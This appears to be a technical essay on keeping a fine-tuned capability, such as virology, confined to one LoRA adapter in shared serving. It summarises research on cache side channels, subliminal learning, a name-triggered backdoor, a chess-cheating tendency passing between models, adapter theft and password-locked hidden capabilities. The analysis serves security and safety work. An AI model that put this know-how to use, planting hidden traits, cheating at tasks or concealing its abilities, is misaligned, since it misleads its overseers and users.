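With separate caches, the server has to process a long document again for each adapter that works on it. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tested a shortcut on Qwen3-1.7B with two ordinary LoRA adapters, one for answering questions about a text and one for school mathematics. The backbone processed the prompt with both adapters off. One adapter was then turned on to process the last token of the prompt and generate the answer, using the backbone's cache.

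With an 8,000-token document already in the cache, the first token of the answer arrived after 30 milliseconds instead of 486, about 16 times faster. Quality usually fell somewhat. The mathematics adapter's accuracy dropped from 54.4% to 49.8%, but when Rajput retrained it from a different random start, the loss was 0.8 points and could have been chance. The question-answering adapter showed no measurable loss on 700-token texts, but it lost 6.6 points at 2,000 tokens and 4.5 at 8,000, although the 8,000-token result is narrowly consistent with no loss. The software copied the cached text for each adapter, so the shortcut did not save memory by sharing storage.

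Confinement depends on which model reuses the other's cache. In Rajput's experiments, an adapter reuses the backbone's cache, so any loss of quality affects the adapter's user, and no adapter influences anyone else's answers. If the backbone reused an adapter's cache instead, this would save just as much computation, but the laboratory's training would influence public answers.

Activated LoRA, which Greenewald and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes reuse exact by changing how the adapter works. The developer chooses a short activation sequence, and the adapter applies only from that sequence onwards:

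- before activation, k = W_K x
- from activation onwards, k = W_K x + (α/r)BAx

An Activated LoRA adapter changes the queries, keys and values only from the activation point onward. A token's internal state depends only on itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values before that point match those the backbone would have computed, apart from rounding. The adapter can therefore reuse the backbone's cache up to the activation point, and the backbone can reuse the part of an adapter request's cache that precedes it. Later cache entries include the adapter's effect, so if the backbone resumes the conversation, the server has to recompute the cache from the activation point.

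Li and colleagues added this method to vLLM by leaving the adapter's identifier out of the fingerprint for blocks before activation. With prompts of 65,000 tokens, the adapter's step finished up to 58 times faster than with ordinary LoRA, and its first token arrived more than 100 times faster. They used random adapters and random prompts, so their tests measured speed but not quality. They report that earlier work found accuracy close to ordinary LoRA's, with a slight loss on more complex tasks, but that the adapters need a higher rank. Rajput's comparison of the two methods was inconclusive.

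In the vLLM version, the software computes the adapter's correction for every token in a request at each adapted layer, then uses a mask to discard the corrections for tokens before activation. This matters for premise 2 because the shared blocks are clean only if the mask is correct. An error in the adapter's code could reach the public assistant through the cache under Activated LoRA, whereas under ordinary LoRA it would stay in blocks that other deployments never look up.

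### What has to be trusted

Huang and Singh call the components that their guarantee depends on the trusted computing base. Adapted to LoRA, it includes:

- the identity and policy services, because every later step will accept a forged credential or a mistaken permission as valid;
- the code that turns a permission into an adapter choice, separately for each request in a batch;
- the records that identify the model and adapter files, since a file under the wrong name would pass every permission check;
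- the cache manager, including any mask that decides which blocks are safe to share;
- the GPU code, the serving program and the machine they run on;
- the counters and logs that the provider relies on to find mistakes.

The tools and document stores the model can use need their own permission checks. If the public assistant can search the laboratory's files, its answers can include their contents even when the adapter is off.

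Huang and Singh did not examine side channels, through which a user learns something from timing or memory use instead of from the answer. Cache reuse could create one, because a delay of 30 milliseconds instead of 486 would be noticeable and would suggest that somebody had recently submitted the same text. Fingerprints that include the adapter's identifier prevent the public from detecting the laboratory's ordinary LoRA requests this way. Activated LoRA removes that protection for text before the activation point, so a public user could submit a suspected laboratory prompt and time the reply. A provider can prevent this by adding a secret value for each customer to the fingerprint, which vLLM supports, but it then loses the efficiency of sharing a cache between customers.

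## When tasks share trainable weights

A change to weights that every deployment uses affects every deployment, even if the server never calls the wrong adapter. Premise 1 rules out such changes. To see how much depends on this premise, suppose that two tasks train the same weights.

### How a step on one task changes another task's loss

A task's loss measures the model's error on that task. To improve at task i, the optimiser moves the weights θ a short distance against the gradient gᵢ of that task's loss:

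θ′ = θ − ηgᵢ

Here η is the step size. Over a short distance, the loss of another task j changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient and the movement (multiply the matching entries and add the results):

Lⱼ(θ′) − Lⱼ(θ) ≈ gⱼ · (θ′ − θ) = −η gᵢ · gⱼ

If the dot product is positive, training on task i also helps task j. If it is negative, task j gets worse.

Take two shared weights, a step size of 0.1 and gᵢ = (3, 1). The step moves the weights by (−0.3, −0.1) and lowers task i's own loss by about 0.1 × (9 + 1) = 1. The effect on task j depends on its gradient:

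- With gⱼ = (1, −2), the dot product is 3 − 2 = 1, so task j's loss falls by about 0.1.
- With gⱼ = (−1, 2), the dot product is −3 + 2 = −1, so task j's loss rises by about 0.1.

If the backbone is frozen and each task has its own adapter of two weights, the gradients in the first case become (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −2) over all four trainable weights. Each gradient is zero for the other task's adapter because the task's loss does not depend on an adapter that does not run for it. The dot product is zero, and here the result is exact, because changing weights that a calculation never uses cannot alter its outcome, however many steps the optimiser takes.

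Sharing fewer weights does not always reduce interference. If the tasks with gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 2) share only the first weight, task j's loss rises by about 0.3, three times as much as when they share both, because sharing the second weight offset most of the harm.

The formula ignores the curvature of the loss, but this often matters less than expected because LoRA changes the model so little. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) predicted the outputs of LoRA-tuned models from gradients measured on the backbone before fine-tuning, with an error below 1% on models with up to 34 billion parameters.

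The formula is also symmetric, so at the same weights and step size each task affects the other equally. Over a whole training run, the effects can be asymmetric because the gradients change as the weights do. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (Krishna, Naik and colleagues, 2025), training on code raised a model's mathematics score by 9.4 points, while training on mathematics lowered its code score by about 1 point.

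### From shared trunks to reserved weights

Multi-task learning began as an attempt to improve performance on tasks by training them together. In the approach Rich Caruana described in 1997, several tasks train a common set of layers, called the trunk, and each task has its own small output layer. What the trunk learns from one task can then help the others. When a task performs worse after joint training than it would if trained alone, researchers call it negative transfer.

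Negative transfer is common when tasks share an adapter. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on ten language-understanding datasets, singly and in all 45 possible pairs. Training on a pair did worse than training singly in 20 cases with full fine-tuning, 24 with bottleneck adapters and 27 with LoRA. When they compressed the backbone to save memory, the count rose to 35 for bottleneck adapters and 33 for LoRA. They attribute the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning to interference between datasets. A small adapter probably has less room to keep conflicting tasks apart.

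A related problem, catastrophic forgetting, can occur when a network learns tasks one after another. Each training step optimizes only for the new task, so performance on the old ones can collapse. Some continual-learning methods prevent this by reserving weights for each task. Progressive neural networks (2016) add new layers for every task and freeze the earlier ones. PackNet (2018) removes the least important weights after each task, freezes the rest and uses the freed positions to train the next task. An adapter on a frozen backbone also reserves weights for each task, but far fewer of them.

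### Sharing one of LoRA's two matrices

Separate adapters take up space, so several designs share part of each one. HydraLoRA, published in 2024, gives every task the same matrix A and trains several B matrices:

ΔW = w₁B₁A + w₂B₂A + … + wₙBₙA

A router sets the weights w₁ to wₙ for each input. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, ten separate adapters have 655,360 parameters, while ten B matrices with a shared A have 360,448, not counting the router. Sharing A reintroduces the cross-task term, because every task now trains it.

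HydraLoRA's designers justified sharing the A matrix across tasks by observing that A matrices trained on different tasks come out very similar, which they took as a sign of shared knowledge. In *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, Ban and Ji (2025) tested whether the similarity came from initialisation instead. They trained separate LoRA adapters on classification and summarisation, starting A from either the same random values or different ones. The two A matrices ended up very similar when they started from the same values, but had little in common when they started from different ones, even when both adapters had learned the same task.

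LoRA's gradients make this unsurprising. If x is the layer's input and g is the gradient at its output, the gradient for A is (Bᵀg)xᵀ. Because B starts at zero, A has no gradient at first, and Ban and Ji found that A changed little over the whole run. Most of the learning happens in B, so two A matrices that start alike stay alike.

This is good evidence that similarity alone does not indicate shared knowledge, but it leaves open whether A could hold such knowledge if a developer trained it to. It also suggests a way to share A safely. *SEQR* (2025) cites a 2024 theoretical analysis which found that an adapter with a frozen random A should perform about as well as a fully trained one. If the provider draws A at random once and never trains it, all its customers can use the same A without their data affecting it.

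Ban and Ji instead shared B in federated fine-tuning, where clients train on their own data and a server averages the parts they share. Each of eight clients trained on one language task and was tested on all eight. The score was ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Clients that shared A averaged 44.30, and clients that shared B averaged 66.32. When the clients' adapters differed in rank, the averages were 40.76 for sharing A and 50.30 for sharing B.

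In these results, clients did better on tasks whose data they had never seen. Ban and Ji present this as successful knowledge transfer, but for a provider trying to confine a skill, it is a leak. If one client were the virology laboratory, the shared B could carry some of its training to the other seven. Sharing helped clients much less on their own tasks, where they averaged 82.51 with a shared B, 81.15 with a shared A and 79.67 with no sharing.

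### The case for shared representations

Some researchers argue that designers have tried too hard to keep tasks apart. In *Align, Don't Divide*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) started with a design that has one A matrix, several B matrices and a router, and that encourages the B matrices to differ. They removed the router and added the outputs together. The B matrices became much more alike, with median cosine similarities above 0.85, yet the average score on five tasks rose from 74.67 to 75.45.

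A further experiment tested whether several B matrices were necessary. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, LLaMA2-7B scored 42.21 with one ordinary LoRA adapter of higher rank and 42.24 with a multi-matrix design that had the same number of parameters. Much of the advantage of the multi-matrix designs seems to have come from having more parameters.

Their own method, Align-LoRA, trains a single adapter to represent different tasks in similar ways. For each task in a batch, it records the mean and variance of the vectors Ax, treats them as a bell-shaped distribution and penalises the differences between tasks:

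L_total = L_language + λL_align

The penalty L_align measures how far apart the tasks' distributions are. For each pair of tasks, it averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the two directions, then adds up these averages over all pairs. If two tasks have means of 0 and 2 along one dimension and each has a variance of 1, the penalty is 2. Moving the means so they are 1 apart reduces it to 0.5.

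At rank 8 on Qwen2.5-7B, Align-LoRA scored 50.28 on BIG-Bench Hard, against 45.61 for ordinary LoRA. A version of Align-LoRA with a different distance measure scored 47.53, below the 48.36 that ordinary LoRA reached at rank 10. The benefit therefore depends on how the method aligns the tasks, so the results do not show that alignment helps in general.

Liu and colleagues wanted a model that generalises to new tasks, and their evidence supports sharing trainable weights for that purpose. The alignment penalty works by making each task's training depend on the other tasks' data. If the training mixture included the laboratory's virology examples, those examples would help determine how the adapter represents everyone's inputs.

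### Measuring the conflict

Tian, Ledent and Sun (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation*, measured the gradients directly. They repeatedly drew two of 16 language tasks, took one example from each and computed the two LoRA gradients on a frozen LLaMA2-7B. Over 5,000 draws, the average cosine between the gradients was −0.054, with a spread of 0.201. (The cosine has the same sign as the dot product but ignores the gradients' lengths. In the worked examples above it is 0.14 and −0.14.)

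Tian and colleagues call this substantial conflict, but the average is small compared with the spread. If the spread is a standard deviation and the values follow a bell curve, the two gradients conflicted in about 61% of draws and agreed in the rest. Whether sharing weights hurts depends heavily on which tasks share them.

Where the adapter sits also matters. LoRA usually changes matrices inside the attention block, where each token divides a fixed amount of attention among the others. In Tian and colleagues' example, "The bank is steep", a finance task needs to connect "bank" with money and a geography task with a river, but raising one share of attention lowers the other. Their method, mtLoRA, instead runs the adapter alongside the whole block and adds its output at the end, so the two tasks don't compete for attention. The average cosine moved to −0.013, and average accuracy on four benchmarks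 rose from 61.1% to 63.1% with the same number of trainable parameters.

They also found that trying to separate the tasks completely is counterproductive. A matrix can be split into independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The strongest fifth of the directions showed 89% alignment between tasks, and the weakest half showed 3%. A mild penalty on all overlap raised accuracy by 1.7 points, but a penalty four times as strong lowered it. mtLoRA therefore weights the penalty by exp(−σ/σ̄), where σ is a direction's singular value and σ̄ is the average. A direction at a tenth of the average strength gets 90% of the penalty, and one at three times the average gets 5%.

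mtLoRA still shares A, so it reduces interference without establishing isolation. On DOTA, a collection of aerial images that they divided into 15 tasks, it reached 91.7%, while LoRA adapters trained separately reached 94.5%. Ban and Ji found the opposite on eight language tasks, where separate adapters averaged 63.36 and their best shared design 67.13. Isolation can therefore cost some performance when tasks have a lot to teach one another, but it can also improve performance when they don't.

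### A shared part trained only on public data

A provider can keep some of the benefits of sharing if no customer's data ever reaches the shared part. SALT, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Pin Once, Swap Light*, splits each customer's update in two:

ΔWᵢ = W̄ + δᵢ

The centroid W̄ is an adapter of about rank 16 for a whole field, such as mathematics. The provider trains it on public datasets alongside a temporary adapter for each dataset, with a penalty of one minus the cosine between each temporary adapter and the centroid. The provider then freezes the centroid, and each customer trains only the residual δᵢ, of rank 1 or 2, on private data. The server keeps the centroid in GPU memory and loads the residuals as requests arrive.

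The frozen centroid is effectively part of the backbone. One customer's training moves only that customer's residual, so the cross-task term is zero again.

On Mistral-7B, a rank-1 residual takes 0.85 megabytes, compared with 13.61 for an ordinary rank-16 adapter. With 512 adapters competing for limited transfer capacity, the server handled 54.46 requests per second instead of 43.42. Accuracy (%) often improved too:

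| Test | In the centroid's training data? | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 16 | SALT, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Yes | 49.67 | 53.88 | 56.88 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | Yes | 63.33 | 66.25 | 69.17 |
| MultiArith (mathematics) | No | 11.03 | 30.35 | 86.21 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | No | 34.80 | 34.80 | 34.31 |
| APPS (code) | No | 16.00 | 18.75 | 19.25 |

The first two rows make SALT look better than it is, because the "private" data was also in the provider's public training set. The bottom three rows are a fairer test, and only MultiArith shows a large gain. That dataset has just 420 training examples of simple arithmetic problems, and the centroid had already learned from thousands of similar ones. SALT scored slightly lower on AQuA, and the multiple-choice format there did not suit the centroid.

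Other ways of sharing would break isolation. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that Share, a continual-learning method, updates its common part as each new user's data arrives, which alters the model for all existing users. Compress then Serve extracts a common basis from adapters that customers have trained separately, so the basis depends on private adapters, and the provider has to recompute it when a customer joins.

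SALT protects customers' data from one another, but it does not limit which customers get the capabilities the provider trains into the centroid. If the provider trained a biology centroid on public virology papers, every customer who used it would get the resulting skill. Dangerous material would have to stay in the laboratory's residual, which might have too low a rank to learn it well.

### Adding adapters together

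Separate training also loses its value if the provider later merges several adapters into one model. Within a single layer, adding two updates P and Q is harmless arithmetic:

(W + P + Q)x = Wx + Px + Qx

The layer's output changes by exactly the sum of the two separate changes, but the rest of the network does not preserve this sum. Suppose the next step outputs max(0, s − 1), where s is the number it receives. The backbone gives s = 0, and each adapter adds 0.8. With either adapter alone, s is 0.8 and the output is still 0. With both, s is 1.6 and the output is 0.6. A developer who tested each adapter separately on this input would see no effect and miss the effect of the pair.

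Adapters can interact without a threshold. If two layers each multiply their input by 1, and each adapter raises a different layer's multiplier to 2, either adapter alone doubles the final output. Together they quadruple it, whereas adding their separate effects would triple it.

Merging adapters can sharply reduce accuracy. When Tian and colleagues simply averaged the adapters for five DOTA tasks, accuracy was 88.2%. With 15 tasks it fell to 2.0%, compared with 94.5% for separate adapters. On a set of language tasks, it fell from 46.1% with four tasks to 16.0% with 16. Some of this loss comes from dilution, since averaging 15 adapters leaves each at a fifteenth of its strength, so the figures do not isolate the effect of interaction between adapters. A provider merging only a few adapters might see a loss closer to the smaller one that Jayaraman and colleagues found when merging adapters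 for two subjects.

Accuracy can depend on the relative strengths of merged parts, even when the parts were designed to work together. In one SALT test, accuracy on GSM8K was 58.65% with the centroid at 0.8 times its trained strength, 55.29% at full strength and 48.83% at 1.2 times that strength. A provider therefore has to test each merged combination it intends to serve at the strengths it will use. Ten adapters allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, before varying the strengths.

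## Transfer through outputs and copied adapters

The laboratory's training can still reach other customers even if the provider freezes the backbone, trains every adapter separately and never attaches the wrong one. The laboratory's conversations may become training data for another model, or somebody may copy the adapter file. Premise 3 excludes both, but whether it holds depends on how the provider handles logs and files, which the server's permission checks don't cover.

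### Transcripts as training data

If the provider trains its next backbone or another customer's adapter on the laboratory's transcripts, the new model learns virology from the ones that discuss viruses. The provider could remove those and keep only the laboratory's emails and code, but research on subliminal learning suggests that filtering by subject may not be enough.

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait by training on outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in April 2026. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers, without the instruction, and asked it about its favourite animal. Students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared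 with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another experiment, a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers, produced a harmful student even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. Cloud and colleagues warn that a model that is misaligned at any point in development could pass the misalignment on to later versions through the data it generates. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* quotes the warning and adds that developers often train models on their own outputs.

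### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and student start as the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the theorem's core in a short calculation.

Let both models start from the weights θ₀, and let training move the teacher by Δθ_T. The matrix J records how fast each output on the student's training inputs changes with each weight. If the teacher has not moved far, its outputs differ from the student's by about JΔθ_T. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves the student by

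δθ_S = ηJᵀJΔθ_T

where η is the step size. The dot product of the two movements is

Δθ_T · δθ_S = η‖JΔθ_T‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. If the outputs reflect any of that change, the student moves partly in the same direction, whatever the outputs are about.

Suppose a model has two weights and one output with J = (1, −1), and the teacher's weights have moved by (2, 1) from the student's. The teacher's output then exceeds the student's by 2 − 1 = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the student moves by (0.1, −0.1). Its second weight moves away from the teacher's, but its overall distance from the teacher still falls from 2.24 to 2.20. If J were (1, −2), the outputs would already match and the student's weights would not change.

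Suppose the teacher acquired the trait by taking one small step to reduce its loss on some task. By the formula for the cross-task effect, a student step that has a positive dot product with the teacher's step lowers the same loss, even though the student has never seen the task.

This guarantee does not apply to a model that starts from different weights than the teacher. Its outputs differ from the teacher's mostly because the two models were different to begin with, so reducing that difference need not reproduce what the teacher learned.

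The theorem covers only a small first step of training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a full training run on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned the digits through the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of pure noise. It then recognised 55.28% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

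The cosine between the imitation gradient and the digit gradient averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive at 78% of the steps. When the researchers removed the part of each step that helped with digits, the student's digit accuracy fell to 10.14%, but it matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that a very weak alignment, repeated over many steps, caused the transfer in this network.

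How much transfers depends on what the student can observe. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect in the digit network to the layers that the digit outputs and spare outputs share, and shows that the number of spare outputs limits how many independent directions can transfer. Zhang and Chen gave the student less to observe. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to match only the teacher's ordinary digit outputs on digit images. In a narrow conventional network, the student made the swap 41% as often as its teacher, but practically none of the confusion transferred in two small convolutional networks.

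### Why a common backbone meets the condition

If the provider trains another customer's adapter on outputs from the laboratory's model, the teacher is the backbone plus a trained adapter, and the student is the same backbone plus an untrained one. The teacher and student have the same starting model because an untrained LoRA adapter leaves the backbone's output unchanged.

The theorem does not apply exactly, because it assumes that the student can change the same weights as the teacher. A new LoRA adapter can change the backbone's behaviour only along the directions its A matrix allows. If A is drawn at random, the student's first step has a non-negative dot product with the teacher's change on average, but not necessarily for every draw.

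In experiments, low-rank students are nevertheless the most prone to subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32, 22.0% at rank 256 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) they had used in training, the rank-32 figure fell to 12.9%.

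*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that transfer is typically absent under full fine-tuning and that low-rank adaptation or explicit penalties on change can induce it. But *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) reports transfer without low-rank adaptation when researchers create the teacher by adding a vector to a model's internal state instead of prompting it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that students of prompted teachers learn such a vector too.

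A different backbone usually blocks the effect, since much of the signal seems to lie in accidental details of one model's weights. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), by Hadley and Gultepe, adding the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer stronger, which supports this explanation. However, the post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism or New York City passed between model families through normal-looking text.

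A backbone pretrained from fresh random weights should therefore be less vulnerable to transfer from old transcripts than one that continues from the current weights. Both could still learn any virology that the transcripts state openly.

### A new capability in unrelated text

Preferences for owls and wolves are simple, and the student could already talk about both animals. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a capability the student lacked could transfer in the same way.

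They created a small neural network with 420 random parameters that maps four whole numbers to four others. Because the parameters were random, no language model could have learned the mapping in pretraining. They trained a teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a rank-32 LoRA adapter on its attention matrices, on 50,000 examples of the mapping. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions explain. A perfect score is 1, and always giving the average answer scores 0. Before training, only 3 of the model's 3,000 answers consisted of four whole numbers. After training, the teacher reached an R² of 0.92.

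The teacher then continued 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 general instructions. The researchers discarded prompts and answers that contained digits or words from the task, and trained a student with the same backbone on the rest. At each position, the student learned to match the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens, excluding any that failed the filter. The student reached an R² of 0.38. A linear formula fitted directly to the task's examples reached 0.27, so the student had apparently learned some of the network's nonlinear behaviour.

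That result is the best of three. With the other two random networks, the students reached 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below linear fits of 0.27 and 0.26. All three students did much better than answering with the average, so each learned something about its network. The evidence that they learned more than a rough linear approximation is weaker, although each beat the linear fit on at least one of the four outputs.

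When the student trained on the tokens the teacher had written, without the probabilities, it learned the answer format but not the skill. Every answer was four whole numbers, as required, but the student's R² was 0.00.

Dubiński and colleagues tested three other traits:

| What the teacher had | Comparison | Student trained on sampled text | Student trained on top-32 probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
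| Skill at predicting the random network (R²) | 0.27, linear fit | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Skill at counting letters (accuracy) | 27.3%, untrained model | 59.8% | Not reported |
| Habit of answering in French after a female name | 0.0%, prompts without a female name | 17.0% at its peak | 23.5% |
| Tendency to cheat at chess | 10.9%, untrained model | Not reported | 58.3% |

Letter counting transferred to the student through only 11,000 ordinary text answers to unrelated instructions. The backbone could already count letters, though unreliably, so the training strengthened an existing capability. The 59.8% result came from adapters on the attention matrices alone. With adapters on all the linear layers, the student reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

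Simple interventions did not reproduce this. The best prompt the researchers tried raised letter counting only to 29.8%, and adding a vector trained for the task at one layer raised it to 48.8%. On the random network, such a vector matched the student at first (0.39 against 0.38), but when the researchers added 0.5 to every input, the vector's score fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29.

The French habit is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, in this case a female name in the prompt. The students trained on number sequences that contained no names or French. The rate varied from 15.0% to 38.8% across three runs, and none of the students answered in French without the trigger. With sampled text, the transfer needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate had fallen to 8.5% by the end of training.

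In the chess test, the model could win only by tampering with the game. After training on 100,000 number sequences, students of a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%.

The results depend on the set-up. With rank-8 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, the French rate never exceeded 1%. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that restricting adapters to the attention matrices is not standard practice. They present their work as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens in real products.

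They also tried another backbone, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. It counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control. It reached 80.9% when they trained it directly on letter counting, so it was able to learn the task.

### Ordinary logs and distillation

An ordinary transcript contains the tokens a model wrote but not the probabilities it assigned to each possible token. Suppose training raises the probability of a word in some context from 20% to 21%. Stored probabilities show this change exactly, while a transcript shows only whether the word appeared. Even after 1,600 draws from the same context, the standard error of the estimated probability is about one percentage point, as large as the change.

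The provider can therefore be fairly confident that a few thousand filtered transcripts on other subjects won't teach a new adapter a complex skill that its backbone lacks. It has less reason to be confident about skills the backbone already has in a weak form, since letter-counting performance more than doubled through training on sampled text. Very large logs are also riskier than small ones, as the French backdoor shows.

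Distillation, in which a developer deliberately trains one model to imitate another (the teacher), exposes much more. A provider that runs both models can record the teacher's probabilities, and training on them is a normal way to make a cheaper model. The provider could keep the laboratory's training out of the public assistant by using the unadapted backbone as the teacher. If it used the laboratory's model instead, removing virology from the prompts and answers would not reliably keep that training out.

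If the provider trains on adapter outputs, it needs to record which adapter produced each one, because a filter that checks only the text cannot detect a trait the text doesn't mention. The cautious policy is to apply an adapter's restrictions to all of its outputs, including those on harmless subjects.

### The adapter as a file

A LoRA adapter works on any exact copy of its backbone, no matter who runs it. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B has 17.4 million parameters and takes up 35 megabytes. If the provider builds on a backbone whose weights are public, anyone who obtains the laboratory's adapter file can attach it to their own copy of the backbone, where none of the provider's permission checks apply. If the backbone is private, a thief also needs a copy of it or a way to transfer the adapter to another backbone.

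Several methods try to convert the adapter's weights directly. *LoRA-X* (2025) moves specially designed adapters between related versions of image generators without further training. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) works on language models. It aligns the main directions of the old and new models' weight matrices, then re-expresses the adapter's update for the new model. It needs no data or training, and the paper reports strong transfer between the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families.

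Chen and colleagues had much less success with LoRASuite, a weight-mapping method. They used it to move film-tagging adapters from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, both Microsoft models. Phi-4-mini scored 26.3% without an adapter and 8.9% with the converted one. The released code did not support these models, so they wrote their own version from the published equations. The original implementation might do better.

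Training a new adapter to imitate the old one is more reliable. Wang and Antognini (2024) do this with synthetic data in *Trans-LoRA*, so a cloud provider doesn't need its customer's original examples. They report that the transferred adapters mostly performed better than the originals, both within and between the Llama and Gemma families.

Chen and colleagues designed Heirloom to move a user's personal adapter to a new backbone on a phone. The old adapted model assigns a probability to each of 15 possible tags for a film. The phone stores these probabilities, unloads the old model and trains a new adapter to match them. Because the two models compare tags and not individual tokens, they can have different vocabularies. They tested 19 users, each with personal tagging habits:

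| Upgrade | Old personal adapter | General adapter on the new backbone | Heirloom, user's stored films | Heirloom, public films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 54.3% | 38.9% | 56.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9% | 46.7% | 59.5% | 58.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0% | 43.3% | 56.7% | 55.1% |

The new adapters kept nearly all the personalisation. When an old model without the user's adapter supplied the probabilities, accuracy was 10.6 to 15.0 points below the old personal model's, so the benefit came from the personal adapter. The stored probabilities for 128 films take up about 3.8 kilobytes.

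Outputs on the adapter's own subject can therefore transfer its training to a different backbone, unlike the letter-counting teacher's unrelated answers. The probabilities aren't essential either, since the new adapter's accuracy was still within 2.7 points of the old model's when it learned only the old model's top tag for each film. Someone who can send many questions to an adapter may be able to copy much of what it does without obtaining the file. But choosing among 15 tags is far easier than virology, so copying the laboratory's adapter would probably take many more answers.

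### When the backbone changes

An update to the backbone can make an adapter file unusable. An adapter for Qwen3-1.7B cannot load on Qwen3.5-2B, because the newer model has 24 layers instead of 28 and three-quarters of them use a different form of attention. According to Apple's documentation, each adapter works with only one version of the company's on-device model. Chen and colleagues say that model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026.

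Some backbone updates change the weights but keep the architecture, so the old adapter file still loads. Chen and colleagues copied the personal film-tagging adapters from Qwen3-4B to a later release of the same design. Accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and the copied adapters got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. The new backbone passed different values to each layer, so the adapters' corrections no longer suited them.

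A backbone update can therefore change the laboratory's results even if nobody touches the adapter, so the provider has to test the adapter again or retrain it. But an update does not reliably disable a stolen copy. The old personal adapters still scored 7.1 points more than a general adapter trained for the new release, and anyone who kept the earlier backbone could keep using them with it.

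## Whether the adapter adds the capability or unlocks it

The claim that only the laboratory's deployment has the virology skill depends on premise 4, the first part of which is that the backbone lacks the capability. Better test scores after training don't establish this, because training may have taught the model something new or may only have brought out something it learned in pretraining but rarely showed. Researchers call the second case elicitation.

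Removing the adapter removes the skill if the adapter taught it. But if the adapter only elicited a skill the backbone already had, that skill stays in every deployment, and a customer who can upload training data might unlock it again with a few examples.

The public assistant may fail at a task when prompted and still be capable of it, so its failure doesn't show that the adapter adds the capability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide capabilities, some of them behind a password, so that they knew in advance what each model could do. Prompting brought out the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task only fine-tuning did.

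### Counting the bits that training adds

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the difference. It treats a model's loss as the length of a message. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, an efficient code built from its predictions needs −log₂ p bits to send that answer. An answer with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit.

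Suppose Alice has a set of questions with their answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have the same untrained model. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions. Both then train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the next one. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice. Some of the bits she sent would have been necessary even with the finished model, because it still can't predict new answers perfectly. Excess description length (EDL) leaves those out:

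EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

The first term is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples. On a graph of loss against training examples, EDL is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss. Training may take several passes through the data, but the curve includes only the first pass.

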